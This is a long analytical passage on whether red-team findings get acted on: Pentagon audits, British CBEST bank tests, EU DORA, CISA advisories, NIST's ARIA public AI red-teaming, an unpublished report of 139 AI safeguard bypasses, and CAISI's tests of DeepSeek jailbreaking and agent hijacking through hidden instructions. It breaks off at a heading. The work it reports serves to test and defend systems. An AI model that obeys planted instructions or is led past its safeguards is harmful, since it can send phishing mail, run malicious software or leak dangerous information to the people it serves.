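In March 2020, the Inspector General published a follow-up audit of how the military had responded to red-team findings. The auditors told US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America, to rank every unrepaired weakness by risk, fix the most dangerous immediately, and put any it could not fix immediately on a plan approved by the command. This closely resembles the advice from 2012. In June 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open, including this one to Southern Command. The weaknesses may have been repaired by then, with the auditors still waiting for evidence.

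The backlog extended well beyond red-team findings. A summary by the DoD Office of Inspector General covered 656 recommendations from the Pentagon's cybersecurity audits. As of August 2020, the department had completed 197 of them and 459 were still open, some dating from 2011.

Better tracking might have kept some of these repairs from being forgotten when someone changed jobs, but a plan includes only what people report. In 2017, GAO found that the Pentagon's Principal Cyber Advisor had closed a task on assessing weapons before it was done. GAO recommended changing the criteria so that officials closed tasks only after completing them.

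The evidence suggests that the lack of a retest was one reason flaws went unfixed, though the auditors did not list it among their main explanations. Where staff wrongly believed that a colleague had fixed a flaw, a second test would have shown that it was still there. The case of the 20 weaknesses came to light because a team tested the weapon again. Even a visit from auditors had some effect, since one organisation wrote its repair plan and another updated its plan only after the auditors arrived.

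The 2024 rules partly achieve this. Organisations must send their reports to the Pentagon's chief information security officer and to the units that protect its networks, so that the recipients can confirm the repairs. Organisations must also have a process for directing money to the most dangerous weaknesses. But the rules set no standard deadline for repairs and do not require a red team to return. An organisation that sets its own deadline could choose a distant one, as the utility with the ten-year Aurora schedule did.

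Red teams probably could not retest every fix. The rules require an annual count of requests that the teams could not meet, so the Pentagon evidently expects a shortage. It could reserve full retests for the most serious findings. For the rest, it could have someone who did not make the fix repeat the relevant steps of the attack.

According to the public record, the military partly acted on these findings. It fixed most of the weaknesses in the 2012 sample, issued at least 15 policies and guidance documents on weapons cybersecurity between 2014 and 2018, and eventually wrote rules for tracking fixes.

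There is also some evidence that the Pentagon's networks became harder to attack. In a report for the 2013 financial year, its test office, DOT&E, found that red teams could consistently break into networks, although commanders seldom let them cause disruption. Five years later, the teams were having more difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*. But the office estimated that the defences were not improving faster than potential attackers' abilities.

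### Cuts at the test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. It also arranges red teams for major commands and passes the teams' findings to Cyber Command. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

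The order left the testing office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94. GAO reported a steeper fall, from 126 civilian posts to 30, because it counted all authorised posts, including vacant ones.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the effects of the changes. They had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to GAO's summary. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months some staff could not reach the central store of test data, according to a letter from members of Congress released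 by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Losing access to old results makes it harder to notice that a new finding is a repeat. GAO's figures cover weapons testing in general and do not show how many red-team findings went unchecked.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E wrote that it had too little data to judge whether the systems Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand a cyberattack. The office repeated recommendations that it had made in each of the two previous years. Cyber Command, which oversees how other organisations respond to red-team findings, had therefore not finished carrying out some of DOT&E's recommendations.

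By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the congressional letter of 12 August. The signers, who were critics of the cuts, asked Hegseth to restore the reports, noting that the law requires an unclassified version. They also said the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations on weapons testing that GAO made in December 2025. GAO had used the 2017 report, one of those removed, as evidence that testers kept finding serious weaknesses in new weapons.

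## Since 2014: supervised tests of banks and published red-team reports

The Pentagon's 2024 rules let each organisation set its own deadlines for repairs. British financial regulators are stricter. After a test under their CBEST programme, a bank must agree a repair plan with its supervisor, who then monitors the work. The Bank of England has run CBEST since 2014 jointly with its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the stability of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers.

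CISA, the American agency that runs Cyber Storm, instead publishes accounts of its own red team's attacks so that organisations it has never tested can look for the same weaknesses.

### How a CBEST test works

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can choose a firm for a test as part of their regular supervision, or request one after a real incident to help check the repairs. A firm can also volunteer. The firm then forms a small control group of senior people, the only staff who may know about the test. The group needs the regulator's approval to add a member.

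The Bank of England's 2024 *CBEST implementation guide* describes the later steps. The regulator begins by naming the firm's "important business services", whose disruption could threaten the financial system, the firm or its customers. The firm then lists the computer systems behind each service. The regulator and the firm agree what the testers should try to do to those systems, such as stealing data, altering records or stopping the service, and a senior executive signs the scope document. Because the scope starts from a service instead of a machine, a successful attack comes with an explanation of why it matters, which many of the Pentagon's findings lacked.

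The firm then hires two accredited companies, one to study its likely attackers and one to attack it. Because the firm hires its own examiners, they have a conflict of interest. The guide therefore requires them to alert the regulator if they suspect that the firm has kept vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its defenders, altered the report or pressed for a flattering result. The regulator can also demand every draft. Since the latest round of tests, it has promised to look more closely at firms that use the same company twice in a row.

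Over about ten weeks, the intelligence company collects what an outsider could learn about the firm, including leaked internal information, and writes attack scenarios based on real cases. As in the Pentagon's tests, the company gets some inside knowledge to make up for its limited time. If the intelligence company finds a major flaw, it must tell the control group immediately, and the firm can repair it. The attackers may later simulate the flaw, so repairing it early does not spoil the test.

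The attack lasts about 14 weeks, far longer than most of the Pentagon's weapons tests. It takes place on the firm's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason against it. The testers try to capture "flags" that represent a real attacker's goals. If progress is slow, the control group can give them a "leg up" to the next stage, which the testers must record in their report. The control group can halt the test at any time, and the testers may stop once they reach a point where they could do damage. Afterwards, they give their opinion of what they could have achieved with more time, so the results take account of the test's limits.

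The firm removes names, internet addresses, system names and similar details from the report before it goes to the regulator. The regulator can therefore learn how far the testers got without holding instructions for repeating the attack.

The control group drafts a remediation plan, and the regulator comments on it until both sides agree. The plan covers the technical repairs, the business risks and the role of the board and senior managers. The firm should also use the findings to look for similar weaknesses in areas the testers did not examine. The test has no pass or fail grade. The supervisor then tracks the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm formally confirms when it has finished each one.

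That confirmation is the weakest step, because the guide's closing phase does not include a second attack. The regulators have since advised firms to have risk managers and internal auditors oversee the repairs, and to assess whether the fixes work in practice. This is more reliable than taking an engineer's word, but the firm is still checking its own work.

Finally, the regulators combine the findings from each round of tests into an anonymized report for the whole sector. Firms that took part have their own plans to follow, so the report is most useful to those that did not.

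### Compulsory tests in the European Union

In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). Its main contribution was a common method, which allowed a bank operating in several countries to take one test that all its supervisors could accept. But each country decided whether to adopt the framework and whether to require firms to take part.

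The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for some firms. Supervisors select these firms by their importance to the financial system and the risks in their technology. Under Article 26, each selected firm must test its live systems at least every three years, although the supervisor can change the interval. CBEST is hardly voluntary either, because a British bank has little reason to refuse a request from its own supervisor, but its rules for choosing firms include no fixed interval. When tests are regular, each one can show whether the repairs from the last one worked.

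DORA lets firms use their own staff as attackers, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use outsiders. Detailed rules that took effect in July 2025 also require testers and defenders to review the attack together afterward. This should help avoid a problem seen at the Pentagon, where the people responsible for a repair sometimes did not know what the red team had found.

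At the end, the firm gives the authorities a summary of the findings and its plan for repairs, and receives an attestation that the test followed the rules. Supervisors in other EU countries can then accept the test. A bank can receive the attestation even if the testers took control of its entire network, so the attestation does not show that the bank's security is good.

The first three-year cycle of compulsory tests does not end until January 2028, so it is too early to judge the tests by their results. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The review is a general assessment by supervisors, not a tally of red-team results, but it gives a rough idea of how common the problems still were nearly two years after DORA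 began to apply.

### The same weaknesses each year

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 tests. The testers succeeded with 469 "tactics", or about 36 per test. This was the first time the regulators had matched their findings to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so there is no earlier total for comparison.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which contributed to the report, noted that the criminal group Scattered Spider has talked help desks into resetting passwords.

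The table compares these findings with those in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | Login details in internal stores that were easy to reach | Login details unprotected on shared drives | Login details in spreadsheets and open shared folders |
| Too much access | Accounts with more rights than they needed | Too few limits on administrators' accounts | Too few limits on administrators' accounts |
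| Undivided networks | Corporate networks with too little separation | "Flat" networks, with development and live systems connected | Poor separation of critical systems, and of development from live systems |
| Poor detection | Missing logs, or logs that firms deleted too soon | Badly tuned tools that missed the theft of data | Badly tuned tools that missed the theft of data |
| Oversharing | Technical details in job advertisements and on social media | Sensitive details in job advertisements | Sensitive details in job advertisements and on social media |

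The same weaknesses recur across the sector. The regulators had already called insecure corporate networks "a recurring issue" in 2023. But the reports do not show whether any particular bank failed to fix its weaknesses, because each report covers only the firms in one round of tests and the regulators do not name them. New participants may have the same problems as earlier ones, as DHS argued about Cyber Storm.

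The regulators also do not give the number of firms with each weakness. A flaw at three firms out of 13 would look the same in the table as a flaw at all 13, so the sector could have improved a great deal without any change in the list. The 2023 report included some successes, such as firms that stopped attacks before they reached important services and firms whose passwords the testers could not crack. The two later reports concentrate on what went wrong.

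Firms did improve on one measure, their day-to-day work of collecting and using intelligence about attackers. They scored poorly on it in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it was the strongest area for most firms. However, firms score themselves before a company they have hired reviews the result. In 2025 they exceeded their targets in every area of threat intelligence, although testers were still finding passwords in spreadsheets.

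The regulators blame much of the recurrence on quick repairs that leave the cause in place. For example, if an engineer deletes a spreadsheet of passwords but the firm has provided no convenient place to store passwords, a colleague will soon make another spreadsheet. The 2025 report therefore urges firms to act on the testers' strategic recommendations as well as fixing the technical faults they list.

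### CISA's published attacks

CISA usually describes a single test in detail, while the Bank of England merges its findings into one summary. CISA (2023) described how its team broke into a large critical infrastructure operator with "a mature cyber posture", kept its access and moved between geographically separate sites. In July 2024, CISA published the results of a no-notice test of a civilian federal agency. After the attack, the team worked directly with the agency's defenders and system administrators on the weaknesses it had found. This lets the people who must fix the weaknesses ask questions, as the nuclear plants could during the Aurora work.

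CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a third test, which the tested organisation had requested. The red team got in through a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a web server remotely. The web shell was left over from an earlier security assessment by another company, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a notice from the American water industry's centre for sharing threat information. A test can therefore make a network less secure if the testers' tools are not removed afterwards.

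CISA's advisory of 25 August 2026 is more informative because it compares two organisations that the red team attacked at the same time with nearly identical methods. One provided water and wastewater services, and the other belonged to the government services and facilities sector, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

The water utility's security team spotted the first break-in and isolated the affected machines within minutes. The testers then continued as if an attacker were already inside, and the defenders caught some of that activity too. At the other organisation, the testers took over several workstations, gained wider privileges and spread to other systems without being detected, according to Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026).

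The red team eventually gained full control of both organisations' domains (the central systems that manage users and computers) and compromised their cloud services. Paganini (2026) writes in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that one organisation did not know about the compromise until CISA told it afterwards. The utility's compromise is weaker evidence of danger from outside attackers, because its defenders had stopped the original attack before the testers changed their approach.

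Press accounts differ on how much of the attack the weaker organisation saw. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the organisation's defenders received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Both accounts could be true if the alerts arrived among so many false alarms that nobody recognised an intrusion. The remedy depends on what happened, because an organisation that receives no alerts needs better sensors, while one that ignores them needs fewer false alarms and staff with the authority to act.

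CISA's advice mainly fits the second problem. It told defenders to learn what normal activity looks like on their networks, tune their tools to it, and remove the internal barriers that kept security staff from responding. It also advised them to set conditions on who can log in, look for unused or excessive permissions, and regularly review their procedures for handling a break-in to their cloud services.

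CISA withheld the organisations' names, so readers can learn how the attack worked and what the defenders missed, but do not know whom to ask about the repairs. Two organisations are also too few to show which difference between them mattered most. However, the attacks on both were nearly the same, which makes it less likely that the utility did better only because its test was easier.

### Cuts to the red team

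In late February 2025, the government ended a contract that supplied staff for CISA's red-team work, and it ended a second one soon afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a senior tester under the first contract, who wrote that the cut had removed "our entire red team and all support roles" and affected more than 100 people. He blamed the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

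CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team and had only ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication. The two accounts could both be true, because an agency can keep its own employees while losing a whole team of contractors. But neither includes the number of testers who remained, so outsiders cannot work out how much capacity the agency lost.

The August 2026 advisory shows that CISA was still publishing red-team results 18 months later, but it is weaker evidence that the agency can still test as many organisations as before. CISA may also find it harder to reach the people who need its advice. Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that the agency had laid off almost all the staff of its Stakeholder Engagement Division.

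The British programme is less exposed to this kind of cut because the firms hire the testers themselves. The regulators still need enough specialists to judge the reports and track the repairs.

### Evidence of fewer weaknesses

CBEST has most of what was missing from earlier cases. Every finding goes to the firm that owns the system and to a supervisor who expects the firm to act, and both know what they have agreed. This very likely leads to some repairs. But the annual reports do not give the share of repairs that firms completed on time, or how often testers got in again through a weakness they had already reported.

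The regulators receive the test reports, the plans and the updates, so they could probably publish both figures without naming anyone, as GAO did with DISA's results. Even a count of the firms that testers breached with the same method in two successive tests would be more useful than another list of common faults.

Counts of reported attacks are a poor substitute for test results. Shepherd (2026) wrote in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the FCA received more cyber incident reports in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half. As with the Pentagon's counts in the 1990s, part of this rise may come from better detection and reporting.

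The evidence that the recommended precautions work is better. In 2023 the regulators observed that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers, and that securely configured basic services slowed less skilled ones. The water utility's quick response to CISA's team also supports this. None of this evidence establishes that testing improved security, because a well-run firm may have had good defences before anyone tested it.

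On the public record, CBEST as a whole is best described as "partly acted on". Firms must agree and carry out repairs, but the same faults keep appearing across the sector. Individual CBEST tests, like most of CISA's, can't be classified while the repairs remain confidential. CISA's team worked with the federal agency's defenders, which suggests that the agency responded but doesn't prove that it fixed everything.

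### Whether banks are a special case

Banks may be the easiest organisations to supervise in this way, because they already answer to a regulator with strong powers and can afford to hire two specialist companies for a test that takes nine to 12 months on average. A town's water supplier or a small government department may have neither the money nor a supervisor who understands the report.

Much of this is right. The quick responses of the nuclear plants and California in 2007 also depended on officials with strong powers. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but it cannot make a private company follow the advice of CISA's red team.

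Wealth and supervision are only part of the explanation, however. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks left systems unpatched even though they have access to public databases of known software flaws. Military commanders had authority, but auditors' checks showed that this was not enough to ensure repairs were completed. Even an organisation with power and money needs someone to keep checking that it has made the repairs.

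A government could easily copy several parts of CBEST. A department could limit knowledge of a test to a few people, choose targets according to the public services they support, and agree on the repairs with someone outside the team that runs the system. In 2024 the British regulators extended the approach to a wider range of financial firms by introducing STAR-FS, a related form of testing.

The supervisor is the hardest part to copy. A ministry that tests itself can appoint an independent body to track the repairs, but that body must be able to delay a project, report to the legislature or impose some other consequence. Otherwise it will be like NERC in 2007, which sent companies advice they could safely put off.

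### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing red-team results carries some risk. CISA describes its team's methods in enough detail for defenders to look for them, and criminals can read the same reports. Even an anonymized summary shows attackers which precautions large firms tend to neglect.

The sector-wide reports probably add little to what a competent attacker knows. Criminals already know that people reuse passwords and that help-desk staff can be too trusting. They would gain much more from learning which firm has a particular flaw, which the regulators do not publish. But a small bank that has never had a CBEST test can use the reports' list of weaknesses to question its own security staff.

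CISA's more detailed advisories name the sector and describe the network, which may let someone guess the organisation, particularly if there are few like it. CISA coordinated the release of at least its two 2024 advisories with the organisations it had tested, which gave them a chance to object to details that might identify them. Waiting until an organisation had closed the route the testers used would be safer still. But a long delay leaves others exposed to the same attack, and an organisation that is slow to make repairs should not be able to postpone a warning indefinitely.

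Attackers would rarely reveal that an advisory had given them an idea, so a lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The risk of publishing also depends on whether defenders can fix the flaw. They can act on a warning about badly tuned alarms without knowing where CISA found them, and an attacker who reads it still has to find a network with the same fault. If a flaw affects one widely used product and has no fix, publishing the method mostly benefits attackers.

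## 2023 to mid-2026: the first government exercises and tests on AI

In 2024, CISA, which runs Cyber Storm, also led the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident. According to CISA's announcement the next day, the four-hour exercise brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and other companies took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

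Over the next two years, governments rehearsed responses to larger AI emergencies, invited the public to attack AI products, and published measurements of what models could do. Outsiders can trace few policy changes to this work.

### Two exercises and a playbook

In CISA's scenario, hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. An agent is an AI program that can carry out a task without a person directing each step. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry*, the exercise had three parts. The organisers brought some officials in only for the third, so companies had to work with people who had missed the start of the incident. This was worth practising because companies in Cyber Storm had often not known what would happen once federal bodies joined a response.

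CISA's announcement quoted ten company executives. All of them welcomed the exercise, and none mentioned a problem it had exposed. Lucas, a participant who works in AI security, was more critical in *Thoughts*. Lucas thought CISA had run the exercise very well but that "information sharing" was too broad a description of the problem. A group like this can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and the Justice Department has different powers and data from the Defense Department. Lucas suggested that companies might already have ways to share information but consider it too risky. If so, a new procedure will not help much until somebody reduces the risk, for example by guaranteeing that a company's report will not reach its competitors.

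Lucas also questioned whether an AI incident differed much from an ordinary cyberattack, and expected fields such as health care and finance to adapt their existing procedures. A four-hour discussion of one hypothetical attack could not settle the question.

CISA had planned to publish a playbook for handling such incidents and then test it in a second exercise, but it tested a draft instead, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The participants this time were AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI. Testing a draft first was better because CISA could still change the text.

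The playbook came out on 14 January 2025, two weeks after its end-of-2024 target. CISA (2025) described the playbook's information-sharing procedures as voluntary and said they could help protect organisations "if adopted". The exercises count as "partly acted on" because they led to written procedures, and the second exercise gave those procedures something close to a retest, but no company has to follow them. CISA also made the scenarios available, so other organisations can run the exercise and compare their responses with the playbook.

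### The FlowGPT scenario

The CISA exercises were mainly for security specialists. In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, reported on three exercises for the kind of officials who advise ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. The organisers used RAND's "Day After" method, which RAND had also used for the Pentagon in 1995.

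The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer had the government's public backing and money. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first of two rounds, the government still had some power over the developer. The second round introduced an equally capable competing model with few protections. This model was "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attacks.

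Similar problems came up in all three countries. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding to them. They had no general assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Acting against FlowGPT meant damaging an asset the government had paid for and admitting that it had backed the wrong company. Officials also had to rely on the developer for information about the model's dangers.

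The participants wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a national response, review their cyber defences, and acquire the technical ability to evaluate models independently. They also found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad warning or no warning. Electricity companies had received only a broad warning about Aurora, in the form of a general advisory.

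The dispute over the threshold is the strongest of these findings, because the planners wrote the script but the officials had to decide for themselves how serious the attacks were. Players in Cyber Storm IX had disagreed about the same thing. The recommendation for independent evaluation may still be right, but the exercise is weaker evidence for it, because the planners had created a situation in which the government could not assess the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, also does this kind of evaluation, so it had an interest in the answer.

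RAND's summary, published on 1 July 2026, lists priorities but no commitments from the three governments. For now, the closest heading is "ignored", although five months is a short time to create a technical agency or negotiate an international agreement. Officials may also have changed their own departments' plans without announcing it.

RAND has run other AI exercises several times with the same scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a "robot insurgency". Repeating a scenario helps separate problems that arise with almost any group from those that depend on the particular participants. The three European sessions had some of this advantage, but each took place in a different country.

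An exercise may lead to action sooner if the organisation running it also controls the systems involved. Breaking Defense reported that the US Army considered giving AI agents more freedom to defend its networks in wartime after its AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, which was set in 2027 and included technology executives. Brandon Pugh, the Army Secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. Officers may come away from a tabletop exercise convinced that human approval would be too slow in a crisis, but the exercise cannot show that the agents would make good decisions without it.

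### Public attacks on AI products

In 2023, members of the public attacked real models rather than the imaginary ones officials discussed. Thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker convention, tried to make chatbots misbehave in an event that AI companies organised with the White House and other partners, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*.

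In September and October 2024, NIST used a similar approach in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran the red-teaming event online. According to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They argue that a company's own testers often know too much about the product, rely on the company's list of possible harms, and have backgrounds that are too similar. Several of these researchers worked for Humane Intelligence, which had developed the format they were judging.

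The red teamers attacked three kinds of chatbot, trying to make a television guide reveal the ending of a series, a meal planner ignore a dietary restriction, and a travel adviser invent facts. NIST suggested, for example, asking for a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. These tasks were harmless substitutes for serious ones. The ending of a series stood in for private or dangerous information, so NIST could publish its methods without teaching anyone to do harm. But a leaked ending is only indirect evidence of danger, because a company may protect instructions for making a weapon much more carefully than the end of a comedy series.

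Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested them in three ways. In model testing, it gave each application a fixed set of questions. The red team then tried to break the application's rules, and in field testing ordinary users tried to get useful answers. In its full report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, with 10 as the greatest risk:

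| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. Comparing the three scores for a single application is more informative. Each application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores, which came from a different method each time. If NIST had used only a red team, the meal planner's score would have been little more than half as high. But its high score in model testing came from only eight prepared questions, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

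It was also hard to decide what counted as a failure. An application could break its rules by revealing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Across 508 conversations from the pilot, annotators initially recorded 185 violations, 445 cases with no violation and 111 they could not decide. A smaller set of judgements, which NIST calls "calibrated", had 49 violations and 218 cases with no violation. Violations made up 29 per cent of the decided cases in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. DISA's testers in the 1990s had an easier question to answer, which was whether they had got into a computer.

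NIST published the results in November 2025, about a year after the red teaming, and a manual for planning similar evaluations on 18 September 2026. The pilot counts as "partly acted on" because NIST developed its method further, but the published scores identify the applications only by letter, so readers cannot check whether the companies fixed them.

### The unpublished report

The best of the ARIA red teamers took part in a second exercise, held alongside the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October 2024. The organisers chose them from the 30 highest scorers, about the top 7 per cent. One participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that people could often get around the protections with ordinary language. This is good evidence that an attacker does not need to be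 a programmer, but it does not show that an average user could do the same, because the organisers had selected participants for their skill.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the exercise's sponsor only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, summarising a WIRED investigation, identifies the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme. The participant also recalls meeting staff from NIST, CISA and the White House science office at the exercise.

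The companies had applied to have their products tested. The Decoder lists four targets:

- Llama, Meta's language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which later became part of Cisco

Two teams tried to make these four products fail in six categories of risk taken from AI 600-1, a NIST framework for generative AI. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful to a red team.

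According to The Decoder, the teams found 139 new ways around the products' protections. Llama could be led to provide information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Participants reportedly found some of the NIST framework's categories too vague to use.

The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report. Unlike the DISA figures from the 1990s, it comes with no count of failed attacks and no explanation of what made a method "new". A count of methods also doesn't measure how reliably each one worked, and one that worked every time could matter more than 50 that worked once.

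The participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), another post on the same blog, that the report they had helped to write "was never published". They suggested a political reason by noting that the date was January 2025 and telling readers to draw their own conclusions, but gave no direct evidence.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held back the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected that the findings were held back because of opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help someone make weapons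 of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

The failure to publish is well established, but the reason for it depends on unnamed sources who do not entirely agree. If the main account is right, officials decided not to publish because of what they expected a new administration to want, without being ordered to. The outgoing government released CISA's AI playbook that month, so it was not withholding everything about AI security. But the playbook did not embarrass any company, and its subject was less politically sensitive.

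None of these accounts mentions classification or a claim of commercial confidentiality. That makes withholding the report harder to challenge in one respect, because an official who does not publish something sets no date for its release. But anyone requesting the report under the Freedom of Information Act knows that it exists, whereas requesters had difficulty learning that the Eligible Receiver 97 records existed.

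Company representatives attended the exercise and may have fixed some of the flaws. Other developers could not learn from the full results, even though a weakness in less widely used languages could easily affect their models too. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same testing, according to The Decoder. The plan also ordered changes to NIST's framework, such as removing the terms "misinformation" and "climate change", but removing terms does not clarify the categories that the testers could not use. As far as the public record shows, the government "ignored" the CAMLIS findings.

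Humane Intelligence held a third exercise in late 2024 with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It tested models for bias in nine countries and languages, online and in person. Kennedy and colleagues write that the results provided data for new benchmarks and identified further work that Singapore's government was pursuing. One of these authors worked for the Authority, so this is partly the government's own assessment. The exercise was still "partly acted on", and it shows that a public body could use such results.

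The US government later used public attacks in another way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within NIST, helped analyse a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan, an AI security company. NIST said CAISI would receive the attack strategies that competitors submitted and use them to improve its own tests. CAISI therefore had a use for the findings from the start, but it could not repair the models.

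### Britain's trend figures

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, found that models completed "apprentice-level" cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months.

Newer models have since made those scores obsolete. The speed of that change is more useful to officials than the scores, because it shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. A ministry that takes a year to respond to a capability test will be responding to a model that few attackers would still choose.

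The institute wanted to promote a shared understanding among governments, companies and the public. No single owner can fix a trend, and the summary assigns no corrective actions, so "ignored" is the closest heading by default. In the FlowGPT exercises, the institute made officials decide what they would do about a capable model, which suggests a better way to get them to use its findings.

### CAISI and DeepSeek, September 2025

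CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and got its present role under President Trump, whose AI Action Plan called for it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how they compared with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

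The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also examined safeguards and security:

- **Jailbreaking:** CAISI used a common technique for getting a model to ignore its protections. DeepSeek's most secure model then responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and the American models to 8 per cent.
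- **Hijacking:** CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents worked on. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey. In a simulated setting, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.
- **Political content:** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

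The jailbreaking result is the clearest, because NIST gives both percentages. In its announcement, NIST gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so a reader cannot tell whether the American agents obeyed the hidden instructions often or almost never. For a company choosing an agent to handle its email, how often the agent obeys such instructions matters as much as which model did better.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results could not support a conclusion about all foreign AI. CAISI was also supposed to both measure models fairly and help advance American leadership in AI, and these two jobs could conflict. The NSA had faced a similar conflict of interest in Eligible Receiver 97.

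### CAISI and DeepSeek, May 2026

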